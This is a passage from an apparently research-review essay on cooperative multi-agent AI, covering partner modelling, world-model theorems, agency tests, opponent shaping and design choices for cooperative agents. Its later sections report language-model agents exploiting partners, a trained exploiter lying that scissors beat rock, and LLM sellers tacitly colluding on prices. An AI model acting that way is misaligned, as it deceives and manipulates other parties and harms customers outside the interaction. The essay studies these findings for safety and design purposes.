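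The two parts may also be less separate than they look. The environment part has to reconstruct everything the agent sees, including the teammate's position and whatever the teammate is carrying. Nothing in the design prevents information about the teammate from ending up in both parts.

The counting argument has a similar weakness, because it assumes that a partner's behaviour can be described without mentioning the kitchen. This is true of some characteristics. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) describes partners by what they can do, and a partner that cannot pick up vegetables cannot do so in any kitchen. But the paper notes that Overcooked also depends on conventions, because many plans work about equally well. A habit of walking clockwise around a central counter does not apply in a kitchen without one, so an agent may still have to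 learn about some combinations of partner and kitchen individually.

The comparison between 100 models and 20 also exaggerates the advantage of dividing the network, because an undivided network can reuse what it learns about one kitchen or partner in other cases instead of storing every combination separately. If it does this well enough, a designer gains little by dividing it in advance.

### What varied training achieves without it

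Jha and colleagues used a method they call cross-environment cooperation, training agents only with copies of themselves but in an enormous variety of randomly generated kitchens. A rigid habit such as "walk to the third square and turn left" is useless in a new kitchen, so the agents had to learn more general ways of working together. These also helped them work with new partners, which they did better than agents trained by fictitious co-play, even in kitchens where only the fictitious co-play agents had trained.

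Eighty people then played with the different agents in two difficult kitchens. Cross-environment agents again did better than fictitious co-play, but they scored lower than E3T, a method that includes a network for predicting what the partner will do. This is evidence for modelling the partner, but it isn't conclusive, because E3T had trained in the test kitchens and its training partners sometimes moved at random, which also makes an agent more adaptable. People rated the cross-environment agents higher for cooperation and bumped into them less often.

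Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied both partners and kitchens. They trained several agents, each with copies of itself, in many kitchens and saved versions from early, middle and late in training. They then trained a new agent to work with these saved versions, again in many kitchens. They call the method cross-environment co-play. The new agent also had to predict the next state of the game from what had happened so far and its own next move. It used a single network that did not separate the partner from the kitchen, which puts it at the third grade of representation.

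The methods differ in several ways at once:

| Method | Varied partners | Varied kitchens | What the agent predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | Yes | No | Nothing extra |
| E3T | Partly, through random moves | No | Partner's actions |
| Cross-environment cooperation | No | Yes | Nothing extra |
| Cross-environment co-play | Yes | Yes | Next state of the game |

Zhang and colleagues first compared methods in a simpler task, in which two agents had to meet at one of two goals. When both the partner and the goal locations were new, cross-environment cooperation scored about half as high as cross-environment co-play.

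Seventy-three people also played Overcooked with six kinds of agent. Agents trained with cross-environment co-play scored highest, although they had never trained in the test kitchens and four of the other five kinds had. One of those four was PACE, a method that rewards an agent for identifying its partner. In this test, agents with varied training and a model that does not separate agents from non-agents therefore did better than agents trained with PACE. The comparison did not include E3T.

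Variety is only part of the explanation. When Zhang and colleagues removed the prediction task, their agents did clearly worse with unfamiliar partners. They also report that Jha and colleagues had tried combining varied partners with varied kitchens, using standard networks, without good results. The partners Zhang and colleagues used in training were not unusually varied. They scored 0.30 in the five standard kitchens on a measure of how differently a group of partners acts in the same situations, compared with 0.43 for a rival method designed to make partners different.

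Prediction probably helps because the next state depends partly on what the partner does. If the partner is about to put an onion in a pot, an agent must anticipate this to predict the pot's contents. The network predicted its human partners' movements better than chance, although it had trained only with other programs. It therefore learned something about its partners without anyone building a division between agents and non-agents into its model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that separating information about the partner from information about the kitchen might make learning more efficient, but leave this for future work.

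Some evidence does favour an explicit model of the partner. *ToM2Vec* (2026) gives language-model agents learned tokens that are meant to represent what their partner is thinking. The agents trained with a single partner, the language model Qwen3-8B, but their improvement in Overcooked persisted with partners they had not met in training. This suggests that agents do not always need to train with varied partners to cooperate with strangers. But language models have already learned from text by many people, so these agents may have had varied experience before they trained as teammates.

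None of these experiments compares a divided and an undivided model given the same training. The counting argument suggests a way to do this. With 10 kitchens and 10 partners, researchers could train both models on the same 30 of the 100 combinations, including every kitchen and every partner at least once, and test them on the other 70. If the divided model did better, the division would be the likely reason. If the two did equally well, the undivided model would probably have learned to reuse what it knew about partners and kitchens without a built-in division.

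## Do capable learners come to separate agents from non-agents unaided?

Zhang and colleagues' agents learned to predict their human partners' movements, although nobody had built a partner model into them. If capable learners often do this, and also come to represent partners differently from pots and counters, designers may not need to build in the distinction between agents and non-agents. Researchers would also need to use the phrase "no model" more carefully, because it may be true only of the code. Training a purely reward-driven algorithm can still produce a network that contains a model of the world, including partners.

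### A world model in every general agent

*General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can reliably achieve a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment. The proof recovers this model from the agent's choices alone, so it covers reward-driven agents as well as model-based ones.

The environment in the proof has a finite number of situations, and the agent can get from any situation to any other. Taking action *a* in situation *s* leads to situation *s′* with a fixed probability P. A world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities. A goal is a sequence of things to bring about, such as reaching a door and then ringing the bell, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The theorem applies to an agent if, for every goal of depth up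 to *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

An agent's choices can reveal a probability. Suppose its partner cooperates 80% of the time after a round of mutual cooperation, and an outsider who doesn't know this number gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. Both depend on the next ten rounds in which the agent cooperates after mutual cooperation. The agent can cooperate now and succeed if its partner cooperates in at most *k* of those rounds, or defect now and succeed if its partner cooperates in more than *k*.

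| *k* | Chance of at most *k* | Chance of more than *k* | Best opening move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12% | 88% | Defect |
| 7 | 32% | 68% | Defect |
| 8 | 62% | 38% | Cooperate |

A perfect agent switches its opening move at *k* = 8, so the outsider estimates the probability at 8/10. An agent that makes mistakes may switch too early or too late. If δ were 0.6, for example, the agent could settle for a 32% chance when 68% was available, and the outsider would then estimate 0.7. By repeating the procedure for every situation, action and outcome, the outsider recovers the whole model. The error in each estimate P̂ is at most

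|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

When P is 0.8 and δ is 0.1, an agent that can handle goals of depth 101, which allows 50 tries instead of ten, gives an estimate within 0.06 of the true value. At depth 10,001, the estimate is within 0.006. An agent that can pursue longer goals, or that fails less often, must therefore contain a more accurate model.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 situations and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still recovered fairly accurate probabilities. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from about 0.16 for agents with 500 steps of experience to about 0.03 for agents with 10,000. However, these agents had a world model by design, so the experiment tests the recovery procedure, not whether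 reward-driven training produces a model.

The original proof assumes that the agent never randomises and that it sees everything relevant about its situation. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions. For agents that randomise, δ has to be below one half. Otherwise an agent could toss a coin between the two halves of each either-or goal and always get at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices would reveal nothing about the environment. Even with this limit, the choices of agents that randomise reveal less, so in the example with 50 tries the error bound rises from 0.06 to about 0.10. Cifuentes also shows that the agent doesn't have to master every goal of a given depth, because a much smaller set of goals is enough to recover the model.

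The theorem depends on goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues also proved that a myopic agent, which considers only the immediate result of its action, needs no world model even if it always chooses perfectly. It has to know which action is best, but not how likely each outcome is. Similarly, a player that cares only about the current round of the prisoner's dilemma defects whether its partner cooperates 10% or 90% of the time, so nobody could infer the percentage from its moves.

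The theorem concerns broadly capable agents, so it doesn't conflict with the evidence that simple rules can sustain cooperation without a model. Pavlov and tit-for-tat each follow one rule, and neither could pursue a new goal on request. The theorem implies that reward-driven training can produce a broadly capable agent only by also producing a model.

### What the recovered model leaves out

The recovered model is just a table of probabilities. Replacing the partner in the example with a weighted coin that came up heads 80% of the time after mutual cooperation would not change the table. The theorem doesn't require the agent to represent the partner and the coin differently.

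The table can include a partner only if the partner's policy is fixed. Meulemans and colleagues set out formally that fixing the policies of some agents in a shared environment leaves an environment with fewer agents, because the fixed ones become part of the surroundings. A learning partner's policy keeps changing, so the table can't include it. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises this problem for learned world models in general. These models work well for a single agent, but simple prediction treats the changes partners cause as noise.

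Counting the partner's policy as part of the situation can restore fixed probabilities. If the partner's learning rule stays the same, a given policy and a given experience always lead to the same new policy, or at least to the same range of policies. But the agent usually can't observe that policy. The recovery procedure also has to return to each situation many times, which may be impossible once the partner has learned. Some partners that never learn cause the same difficulty. After defecting once against grim trigger, for example, the agent can't get back to mutual cooperation.

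The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan, even though an outsider can extract that model from the agent's policy.

### How to tell an agent from a device

To find out whether a network separates agents from other things, researchers need a test of which things are agents. The available tests give conflicting results even for simple systems such as a thermostat and a chess program.

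Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of predicting what a system will do. A device description specifies the system's response to each input. An agent description specifies a goal and predicts that the system will mostly do whatever best achieves it. If both start with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

probability that the system is an agent = M(agent) / [M(agent) + M(device)]

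where M(agent) and M(device) are the probabilities that the two kinds of description assigned to the behaviour before it happened. In the general version of the test, simpler descriptions count for more.

By this test a thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when the room is colder than the setting" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple. A chess program is clearly an agent, because "it tries to win at chess" is much shorter than a complete description of how it responds to every position. Orseau and colleagues say the same of a network that plays Go, even if it only reacts to the board without looking ahead.

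They tried the test on a triangle that moves around a grid with four coloured balloons. If the triangle is a device, it reacts only to the cell in front of it and its own last move, whereas an agent heads for one of the balloons. Even with that limit, a device could follow any of hundreds of trillions of rules. Suppose the triangle is already moving up, continues for six more cells and lands on the red balloon, with the other three balloons directly behind it. Their formulas give a probability of about 89% that it is an agent. If it keeps moving up for another six cells, the probability drops to about 0.02%, because a rule such as "keep going" now predicts the path far better than any of the goals.

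The result depends on the observer's prior knowledge and computing power. With unlimited computation, a device description can include a program that works out the best action for any goal, which adds a fixed length to the description. An undivided model could then predict agents almost as well as a divided one. On this account, the division helps mainly by saving effort, so a learner has most reason to develop it when its memory or computing power is limited.

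A good partner also doesn't have to count as an agent. Tit-for-tat is easy to describe as a mechanism, because "copy the last move" is a very short rule, yet an agent can cooperate with it indefinitely. A learner could reasonably classify tit-for-tat as a mechanism and would lose nothing by doing so.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) proposes a causal test for agency. Roughly, an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. Suppose someone rewires a thermostat so that its "heat" signal cools the room. The thermostat will keep sending the signal as the room gets colder, so it fails the test. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the wiring, so the thermostat and its designers together pass.

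A chess program may or may not count as an agent. Suppose someone changes the rules so that delivering checkmate loses the game. A program that searches through possible moves will play differently once it has the new rules. A network with fixed weights will play as before unless it is trained again, so whether it counts as an agent depends on whether the system under test includes the training process.

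This test separates partners by whether they can learn. Tit-for-tat fails because it copies its partner's last move whatever the payoffs are. A naive learner passes because it would learn a different policy if the payoffs were different. LOLA predicts how this kind of partner learns. An agent could run a version of the test itself by changing how it responds to a partner's cooperation and watching whether the partner adapts.

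Both tests start with a system that someone has already picked out. An information-based approach is meant to find agents in unlabelled data by looking for Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of input and output variables that forms a boundary around a system. Once we know the values of these variables, knowing what is inside the boundary doesn't further help us predict what happens next outside it, and vice versa. In practice, a program groups variables that carry a lot of information about each other, then checks whether each group has such a boundary, allowing for small leaks of information. If the check fails, it tries again with fewer groups.

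A thermostat has a boundary of this kind, with the temperature reading as its input and the heater switch as its output. So does a chess program, with the board as its input and its moves as its output. The boundary marks each as a separate system but doesn't show whether it pursues a goal. Determining that takes a further step, such as working out what reward would explain the system's choices.

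Cooperating agents are a hard case for this approach. In simulations with simple controllers, the program merged agents that interacted or shared resources into a single agent. It also merged agents that always did the same thing, as two copies do when they cooperate in every round. The method also needs data on what happens inside each agent, which a learner usually can't observe in its partner.

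Researchers who can inspect the internals of both agents could use the same measure to check whether one models the other. They would test whether adding the first agent's memory to everything else they know about that agent improves their predictions of the second agent's next action. If it does, the memory contains information about the second agent.

### Looking inside trained networks

*Understanding the World to Solve Social Dilemmas using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ríos, Quijano and Giraldo, 2023) provides some direct evidence about what a network learns when nobody tells it which things are agents. The experiment placed two self-interested agents in a small world with one patch of apples. The apples grew back faster when more were left nearby, but the patch was gone if the agents ate the last one. Each agent saw part of the world as raw images and could fire a laser that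 temporarily removed the other agent.

Some of the agents trained with DreamerV2, a version of the method that Leroy-Stone proposes to extend. DreamerV2 learns one undivided model of what will happen next, so it belongs to the third grade of representation. The others trained with PPO or R2D2, which are reward-driven methods. After 2,000 episodes, the reward-driven agents were still stripping the patch bare, while the DreamerV2 agents had learned to wait for more apples to grow when only one was left.

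Ríos and colleagues then used the trained model to generate predicted images from chosen starting points. The other agent appeared in these images, sometimes eating apples in the middle of the map. It usually looked like a blur over several cells, which suggests that the model was uncertain about where the agent would go. They also plotted the network's internal states with t-SNE, which places similar states close together in two dimensions. The states clustered by how many apples were left and whether the other agent was present.

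The model had therefore learned something about the other agent, but this doesn't show that it represented the other agent as an agent. A ball rolling unpredictably around the map might produce the same kind of blur, and scenes that contained the ball might also form a cluster. A better test would add moving objects to the world, then introduce an unfamiliar-looking agent. If the model had learned a general distinction between agents and objects, it should represent the new agent more like the old agent than like the objects.

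It is also unclear how much these agents were cooperating. The model predicted attacks on the other agent, and Ríos and colleagues conclude that the agents treated each other as threats. Shooting the other agent also protects the apples, at least for a while. The measure of success was the average reward per agent, which is the same whether each agent eats 50 apples or one eats 100 and the other eats none.

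Another weakness of the comparison between methods is that all the agents trained for the same number of episodes, although model-based methods often need less experience to learn. The reward-driven agents might have learned to preserve the apples if they had trained for longer.

Even clear evidence that a network contains information about its partner wouldn't show that the network uses it. Researchers often look for such information with a probe, a small program they train to read a particular fact from the network's internal activity, such as whether the other agent is about to eat an apple. The probe may succeed even if the network doesn't use that fact to choose its actions. A powerful probe may also compute the answer from simpler information, like the positions of the agent and the apple.

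To show that the network uses the information, researchers have to intervene on its internal activity. They could make it encode a partner that is leaving, while the partner stays where it is in the image. If the agent then behaves as if its partner were leaving, its choices depend on that representation. Ríos and colleagues' evidence consists of predicted images and clusters, and includes no such intervention.

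Zhang and colleagues removed the prediction task from training but didn't intervene on the finished network, so their result doesn't show whether that network relied on a separate representation of its partner. The recovery procedure of Richens and colleagues can show that an agent's choices depend on how likely its partner is to cooperate, but it can't show how the network stores this probability, because it doesn't examine the network's internals.

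An intervention could also test whether a network separates agents from non-agents. Researchers would find the internal activity that encodes one agent's goal, then apply the same change to the network's representations of a second agent and of a moving object. If the change altered the network's predictions about what the second agent would do but had no coherent effect on its predictions about the object, the network would have a way of representing goals that it uses only for agents. If the change worked equally well on both, the network would be representing them as the same kind of thing.

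Language models are a weaker test of whether learners come to separate agents from non-agents unaided. Their training text already marks agents with names, pronouns and verbs such as "want" and "believe", so human writers have in effect supplied the labels. A network that learned only from images and rewards, as in the apple world, would have to learn the distinction without those labels.

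## What follows for the design of cooperative AI

A developer who wants an agent to cooperate has to decide what to build into it and what to leave to training. The cooperative AI literature contains two opposing recommendations.

### A capability to build in, or a result of training

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe and colleagues list four things that help agents cooperate: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. They illustrate understanding with two researchers who each choose between projects C and D. One always prefers C, while the other doesn't mind which project they choose as long as they work together.

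| | Second chooses C | Second chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| **First chooses C** | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| **First chooses D** | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

On these payoffs, the first researcher should choose C only if the second is more than about 52% likely to choose it. If the first doesn't know what the second prefers, the first may choose D, and both lose. Knowing the partner's preferences solves the problem here because neither researcher has a reason to choose D when the other chooses C.

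Dafoe and colleagues define understanding broadly enough that it need not involve an explicit model of the partner as an agent. Their definition includes predictions that are only implicit in a policy, such as one produced by evolution or reward-driven training, so even a tit-for-tat player counts as understanding its partner. They expect explicit reasoning to matter more for starting cooperation than for keeping it going, because agents that have always defected have no experience of cooperation to learn from.

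In his thesis *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Tobias Baumann argues that successful learning does not automatically produce cooperation. A conventional learner detects the immediate gain from defecting much more easily than the later damage to cooperation. He concludes that algorithms need to reason explicitly about how their partners learn, as LOLA does.

Weis and colleagues consider this machinery unnecessary if agents train with varied partners. They expect their approach to work for large language models, which already adapt to what they see in a conversation and have trained on many different tasks, but their evidence comes from small networks playing one game.

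### When each developer picks its own algorithm

Agents that meet in practice will often come from different developers, and each developer will want an algorithm that serves its own customers. Clifton and Riché (2020), in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, treat this choice as a game in its own right. The developers' moves are learning algorithms, and their payoffs are the average rewards their agents earn in the long run. Two algorithms σ₁ and σ₂ form a "learning equilibrium" if neither developer can gain by switching alone. For the first developer, this means that

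V₁(σ₁′, σ₂) ≤ V₁(σ₁, σ₂) for every available algorithm σ₁′

and the same must hold for the second.

An algorithm can do well against copies of itself and still fail this test. The results for LOLA and M-FOS given earlier provide an example, although they come from two different papers and so are only roughly comparable:

| | Rival deploys LOLA | Rival deploys M-FOS |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer deploys LOLA** | 0.96, 0.96 | −0.09, 1.27 |
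| **Developer deploys M-FOS** | 1.27, −0.09 | 0.99, 0.99 |

Two LOLA agents cooperate, but either developer could get a higher payoff by switching to M-FOS and exploiting the other's agent. If both switch, the agents cooperate again and neither developer gains by switching back. However, pairs of M-FOS agents needed a special training schedule to cooperate, and rival developers would have to agree on one.

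The same problem affects attempts to make agents fairer. In one exercise in the Cooperative AI Foundation's curriculum, students explain why companies would avoid training their agents to dislike unequal payoffs without outside pressure or an agreement with one another. One likely reason is that a company loses out when its agent gives up some of its gains, while much of the benefit goes to other companies' customers.

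Clifton and Riché therefore look for learning equilibria that also maximise a measure of total welfare, such as the sum of the players' payoffs. Developers could then adopt the cooperative algorithm without worrying that a rival would gain by choosing a different one.

### Learning tit-for-tat

Their proposal, learning tit-for-tat, cooperates with a partner that is learning to cooperate and punishes one that isn't. The difficulty is telling them apart. An agent sees its partner's actions but not the algorithm behind them, and a cooperative learner that is still exploring will sometimes defect by chance. The agent therefore learns four things:

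1. A cooperative policy, which it trains on the sum of both players' rewards.
2. A punishment policy, which it trains to make the partner's reward as low as possible.
3. A prediction of how the partner would act if it were also learning from the sum of rewards. This requires an estimate of how much the partner explores.
4. A prediction based only on the partner's actions, with no assumption about what it is trying to learn.

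After each game of 20 rounds, the agent compares how well the two predictions fit the partner's recent actions. If the fourth fits clearly better than the third, the agent punishes the partner for one game. It also announces the punishment, so that a partner of the same kind doesn't retaliate.

Suppose a cooperative learner would defect by chance in 5% of rounds, and the partner has defected in 5 of the last 20. The average log-probability of the partner's moves is −0.79 under the cooperative prediction and −0.56 under a second prediction, learned from its past moves, that it defects a quarter of the time. The second prediction fits better, but 20 rounds could be misleading. The agent therefore resamples the record many times and punishes only if the second prediction fits better in at least a share *q* of the samples. In this example, it would punish if *q* were 0.55 but not if *q* were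 0.95.

Clifton and Riché tested the method in the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, where pairs of these agents learned to cooperate. They also built an exploiter that runs the same test on its own behaviour and defects whenever it expects to go unpunished, but it also ended up cooperating. Against a naive selfish learner, the original agent punished effectively but earned little itself.

The choice of *q* is also strategic. The table shows average payoffs over 4,000 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with 2 added to match the payoffs used so far. The exploiter assumes that its partner's *q* is 0.95.

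| | Learning tit-for-tat, *q* = 0.55 | Learning tit-for-tat, *q* = 0.95 | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Learning tit-for-tat, *q* = 0.55** | 0.72, 0.80 | 1.02, 0.62 | 1.09, 0.19 |
| **Learning tit-for-tat, *q* = 0.95** | 0.79, 0.94 | 0.89, 0.89 | 0.59, 1.02 |

Two cooperative agents do better with the more lenient test, probably because it raises fewer false alarms. But a developer who knows that its rival uses the lenient test can earn 1.02 by deploying the exploiter, compared with 0.19 if the rival uses the stricter test. In the equilibrium of the full game, which includes a few more settings, the first developer uses the lenient test 88% of the time and the strict one otherwise, while the second deploys the exploiter 12% of the time. They average 0.77 and 0.92 respectively, compared with 0 for mutual defection. By the last games of each match, every pairing had reached full cooperation,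 so the exploiter's advantage matters less in longer interactions.

The method requires developers to agree in advance on a measure of welfare and agents to know each other's rewards, which gives developers a reason to misreport those rewards. The agent also recognises only one family of cooperative learners, so it might punish a partner that cooperates in an unfamiliar way. A related problem, raised by Baumann, is that in realistic settings many outcomes could count as cooperation, and an outcome that seems fair to one side can look like exploitation to the other.

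### What happens when language models train together

Language models learn from human text before they interact with any partner, which could make them more cooperative than agents trained from scratch. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether any such advantage lasts through further training. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with a standard reward-driven method, in which each agent treats the other as part of its environment. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, every model's payoff started above the payoff for mutual defection and fell towards it. The models also became greedy in two bargaining games.

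In one of these, Trust-and-Split, two agents divide ten coins. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the one with the winning hand values each coin at 10 while the other values it at 1. They exchange messages and then each claims a number of coins. If the claims add up to more than ten, the agents receive coins in proportion to their claims. If both always claim everything, each gets five coins, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. If they tell the truth and give all the coins to whoever values them more, the average is 50. The greedy models described their hands honestly and then claimed everything.

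Piche and colleagues tried two remedies. The first trained agents on the sum of both players' rewards. The second, Advantage Alignment, changes how much each move is reinforced. An advantage measures how much better a move turned out than expected. Ordinary training reinforces a move by the agent's own advantage, A₁, while Advantage Alignment uses

A₁ + βγA₂S

where A₂ is the partner's advantage, S is a discounted sum of the agent's own earlier advantages, and β sets the strength of the extra term. Suppose that helping costs the agent 1 and benefits its partner by 2, and that βγ is 1. If the agent has recently done well and S is 1, the total is −1 + 2 = 1, so training reinforces helping. If S is −1, the total is −3, and training discourages it. The agent therefore learns to help when the game has been going well for it and to stop when it hasn't.

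The average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split were as follows:

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Trained on the sum | Trained on the sum | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Trained on the sum | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
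| Advantage Alignment | Trained on the sum | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Agents trained on the sum of rewards did best with each other but had no defence against greedy partners. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment earned somewhat less with each other but were better protected against greedy partners. However, they also exploited partners that cooperated unconditionally.

Without the extra term, agents became greedy in all three training runs, even though they also played against their own earlier versions. This counts against the idea that any variety of partners is enough, but it isn't a direct test of Weis and colleagues' proposal, because an agent's earlier versions vary much less than randomly drawn strategies. Playing against earlier versions did help agents that had the extra term. When these agents didn't do so in the other bargaining game, their average fell from 111 to 83, about what greedy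 agents earn.

Two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs ended in greedy behaviour. The method also failed on another model, Olmo 3, when Piche and colleagues reused the settings they had chosen for Qwen.

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Segura and colleagues tested whether a language model could influence how its partner learned. Both agents were copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B. One updated after every 20-round game, while the other, the shaper, updated only after five games and saw a running count of past outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners each scored 1 per round, the payoff for mutual defection. The shaper scored 3.96 and its partner 0.10. The shaper first cooperated enough to keep its partner cooperating, then gradually defected more.

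The same method improved results for both players in the stag hunt, where hunting a stag together gives the highest reward but hunting a hare alone is safer. Ordinary learners usually ended up hunting hares and averaged a reward of 1.30, while a shaper and its partner each got about 3.96. All of these agents communicated only through their moves, so the experiments don't show how shaping would work between models that can talk.

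More recent work suggests that rewarding only the final result may be too crude. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Yu and Li (2026) trained models on games where players have hidden roles and vote. Training on wins and losses alone did not reliably teach the models to play well, but they improved when training also included signals for reading and influencing other players.

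### Five design choices

Designers first have to choose the agent's training partners. Varied partners help if some of them make cooperation worthwhile and the agent has to work out which ones do. Agents that train only with copies of themselves may learn habits that fail with anyone else, as the pricing algorithms' habits did after re-matching. Varied partners require more training, and agents may learn to extort before they learn to cooperate.

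Supplying partner identities can reduce cooperation. Weis and colleagues' agents defected when they received labels, and Son and colleagues' agents cooperated less when they could recognise partners but saw only one past move. Identities still help an agent keep track of a partner's record, so a developer could supply them along with long histories and withhold the identities for part of the training. An agent without labels has to learn about a new partner by playing, and it can lose early rounds as a result. Piche and colleagues' agents lost the first round to every constant defector because they began by cooperating.

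A component that predicts partners is most useful when the best move depends on what the partner will do, or when the agent plans several rounds ahead. Zhang and colleagues got some of this benefit from a network that predicted the whole game, so a developer could try that first. Another option is Advantage Alignment, which uses the partner's advantages only during training. But that training requires both players' rewards, which rival developers may not want to share.

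Changing an agent's objective affects its motivation directly, but a fixed concern for its partner leaves it open to exploitation. When Segura and colleagues rewarded their shaper with the sum of both payoffs, it cooperated while its partner defected. They got mutual cooperation by raising only the shaper's reward for that outcome.

Baumann proposes that an agent's concern for its partner should depend on the partner's concern for it. The agent maximises V₁ + αV₂, where V₁ is its own expected reward and V₂ is its partner's. It sets α to its estimate of the weight the partner gives to the agent's reward, plus a small bonus for generosity. In the prisoner's dilemma, such an agent cooperates when α is above 0.5. Suppose two agents start at 0.4 and can estimate each other's weights accurately. Without the bonus, they stay at 0.4 and keep defecting. With a bonus of 0.05, they move to 0.45, 0.50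 and then 0.55, and start to cooperate. A partner with no concern for the agent would get a weight of only 0.05. The partner's weight is hard to estimate, since a partner may act badly because it misunderstands the situation. Baumann has not tested the method experimentally.

The last choice is how to test an agent before release. A test should include partners from other training runs and other developers, and report each player's payoff separately. Partners that always defect would show whether the agent can be exploited, and partners that always cooperate would show whether it exploits others. A harder test is to freeze the agent and train a new one to earn as much as possible against it. When Piche and colleagues ran this test on GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning effort, the new agent learned to exploit it, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock. Against a frozen Advantage Alignment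 agent, the new agent learned to cooperate. This method requires a training run for every test and cannot rule out a better exploiter. It also misses changes in an agent that keeps learning after release, which developers would have to test while it learns.

### Safety trade-offs

A separate partner model could make an agent easier to supervise. If a learning tit-for-tat agent starts to punish, its developer can look up the two predictions it compared and check whether the evidence justified punishment. An undivided network has no such record, so researchers would need probes and interventions to find out what it had inferred about its partner.

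An agent can also use the same knowledge to manipulate others. Dafoe and colleagues warn that some cooperative capabilities are closely related to coercive ones. Yu and Li improved their models using signals that included influence over other players, in games that reward hiding one's role. But leaving out the partner model doesn't remove the danger. The shaper in Segura and colleagues' experiments had no separate component for its partner and still learned to exploit that partner.

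Researchers can prove results about simple learners, such as Q-learners with small tables, and can calculate exactly how a partner could exploit them. An outsider can use the same analysis to exploit them in practice.

Cooperation between agents can also harm people outside the interaction. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) had language models set prices as the four sellers in a simulated market. The models could not communicate and were instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of coordination. A seller could raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 a round by undercutting the monopoly price while the others kept charging it. Even so, groups of four Claude models captured 79% of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing, Gemini groups 72%, and DeepSeek groups 24%. GPT groups captured none, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers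 away.

Mixing models from different developers did not reliably protect customers. Markets that combined Gemini with another model were more collusive than expected from the single-model markets, and only the market with one of each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Lee used each developer's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible, so stronger models may behave differently. If developers measured cooperation by the sellers' joint profit, the Claude and Gemini markets would score well, even though their customers paid more than the competitive price. A release test therefore has to include the payoffs of people the agents affect who take no part in the game.
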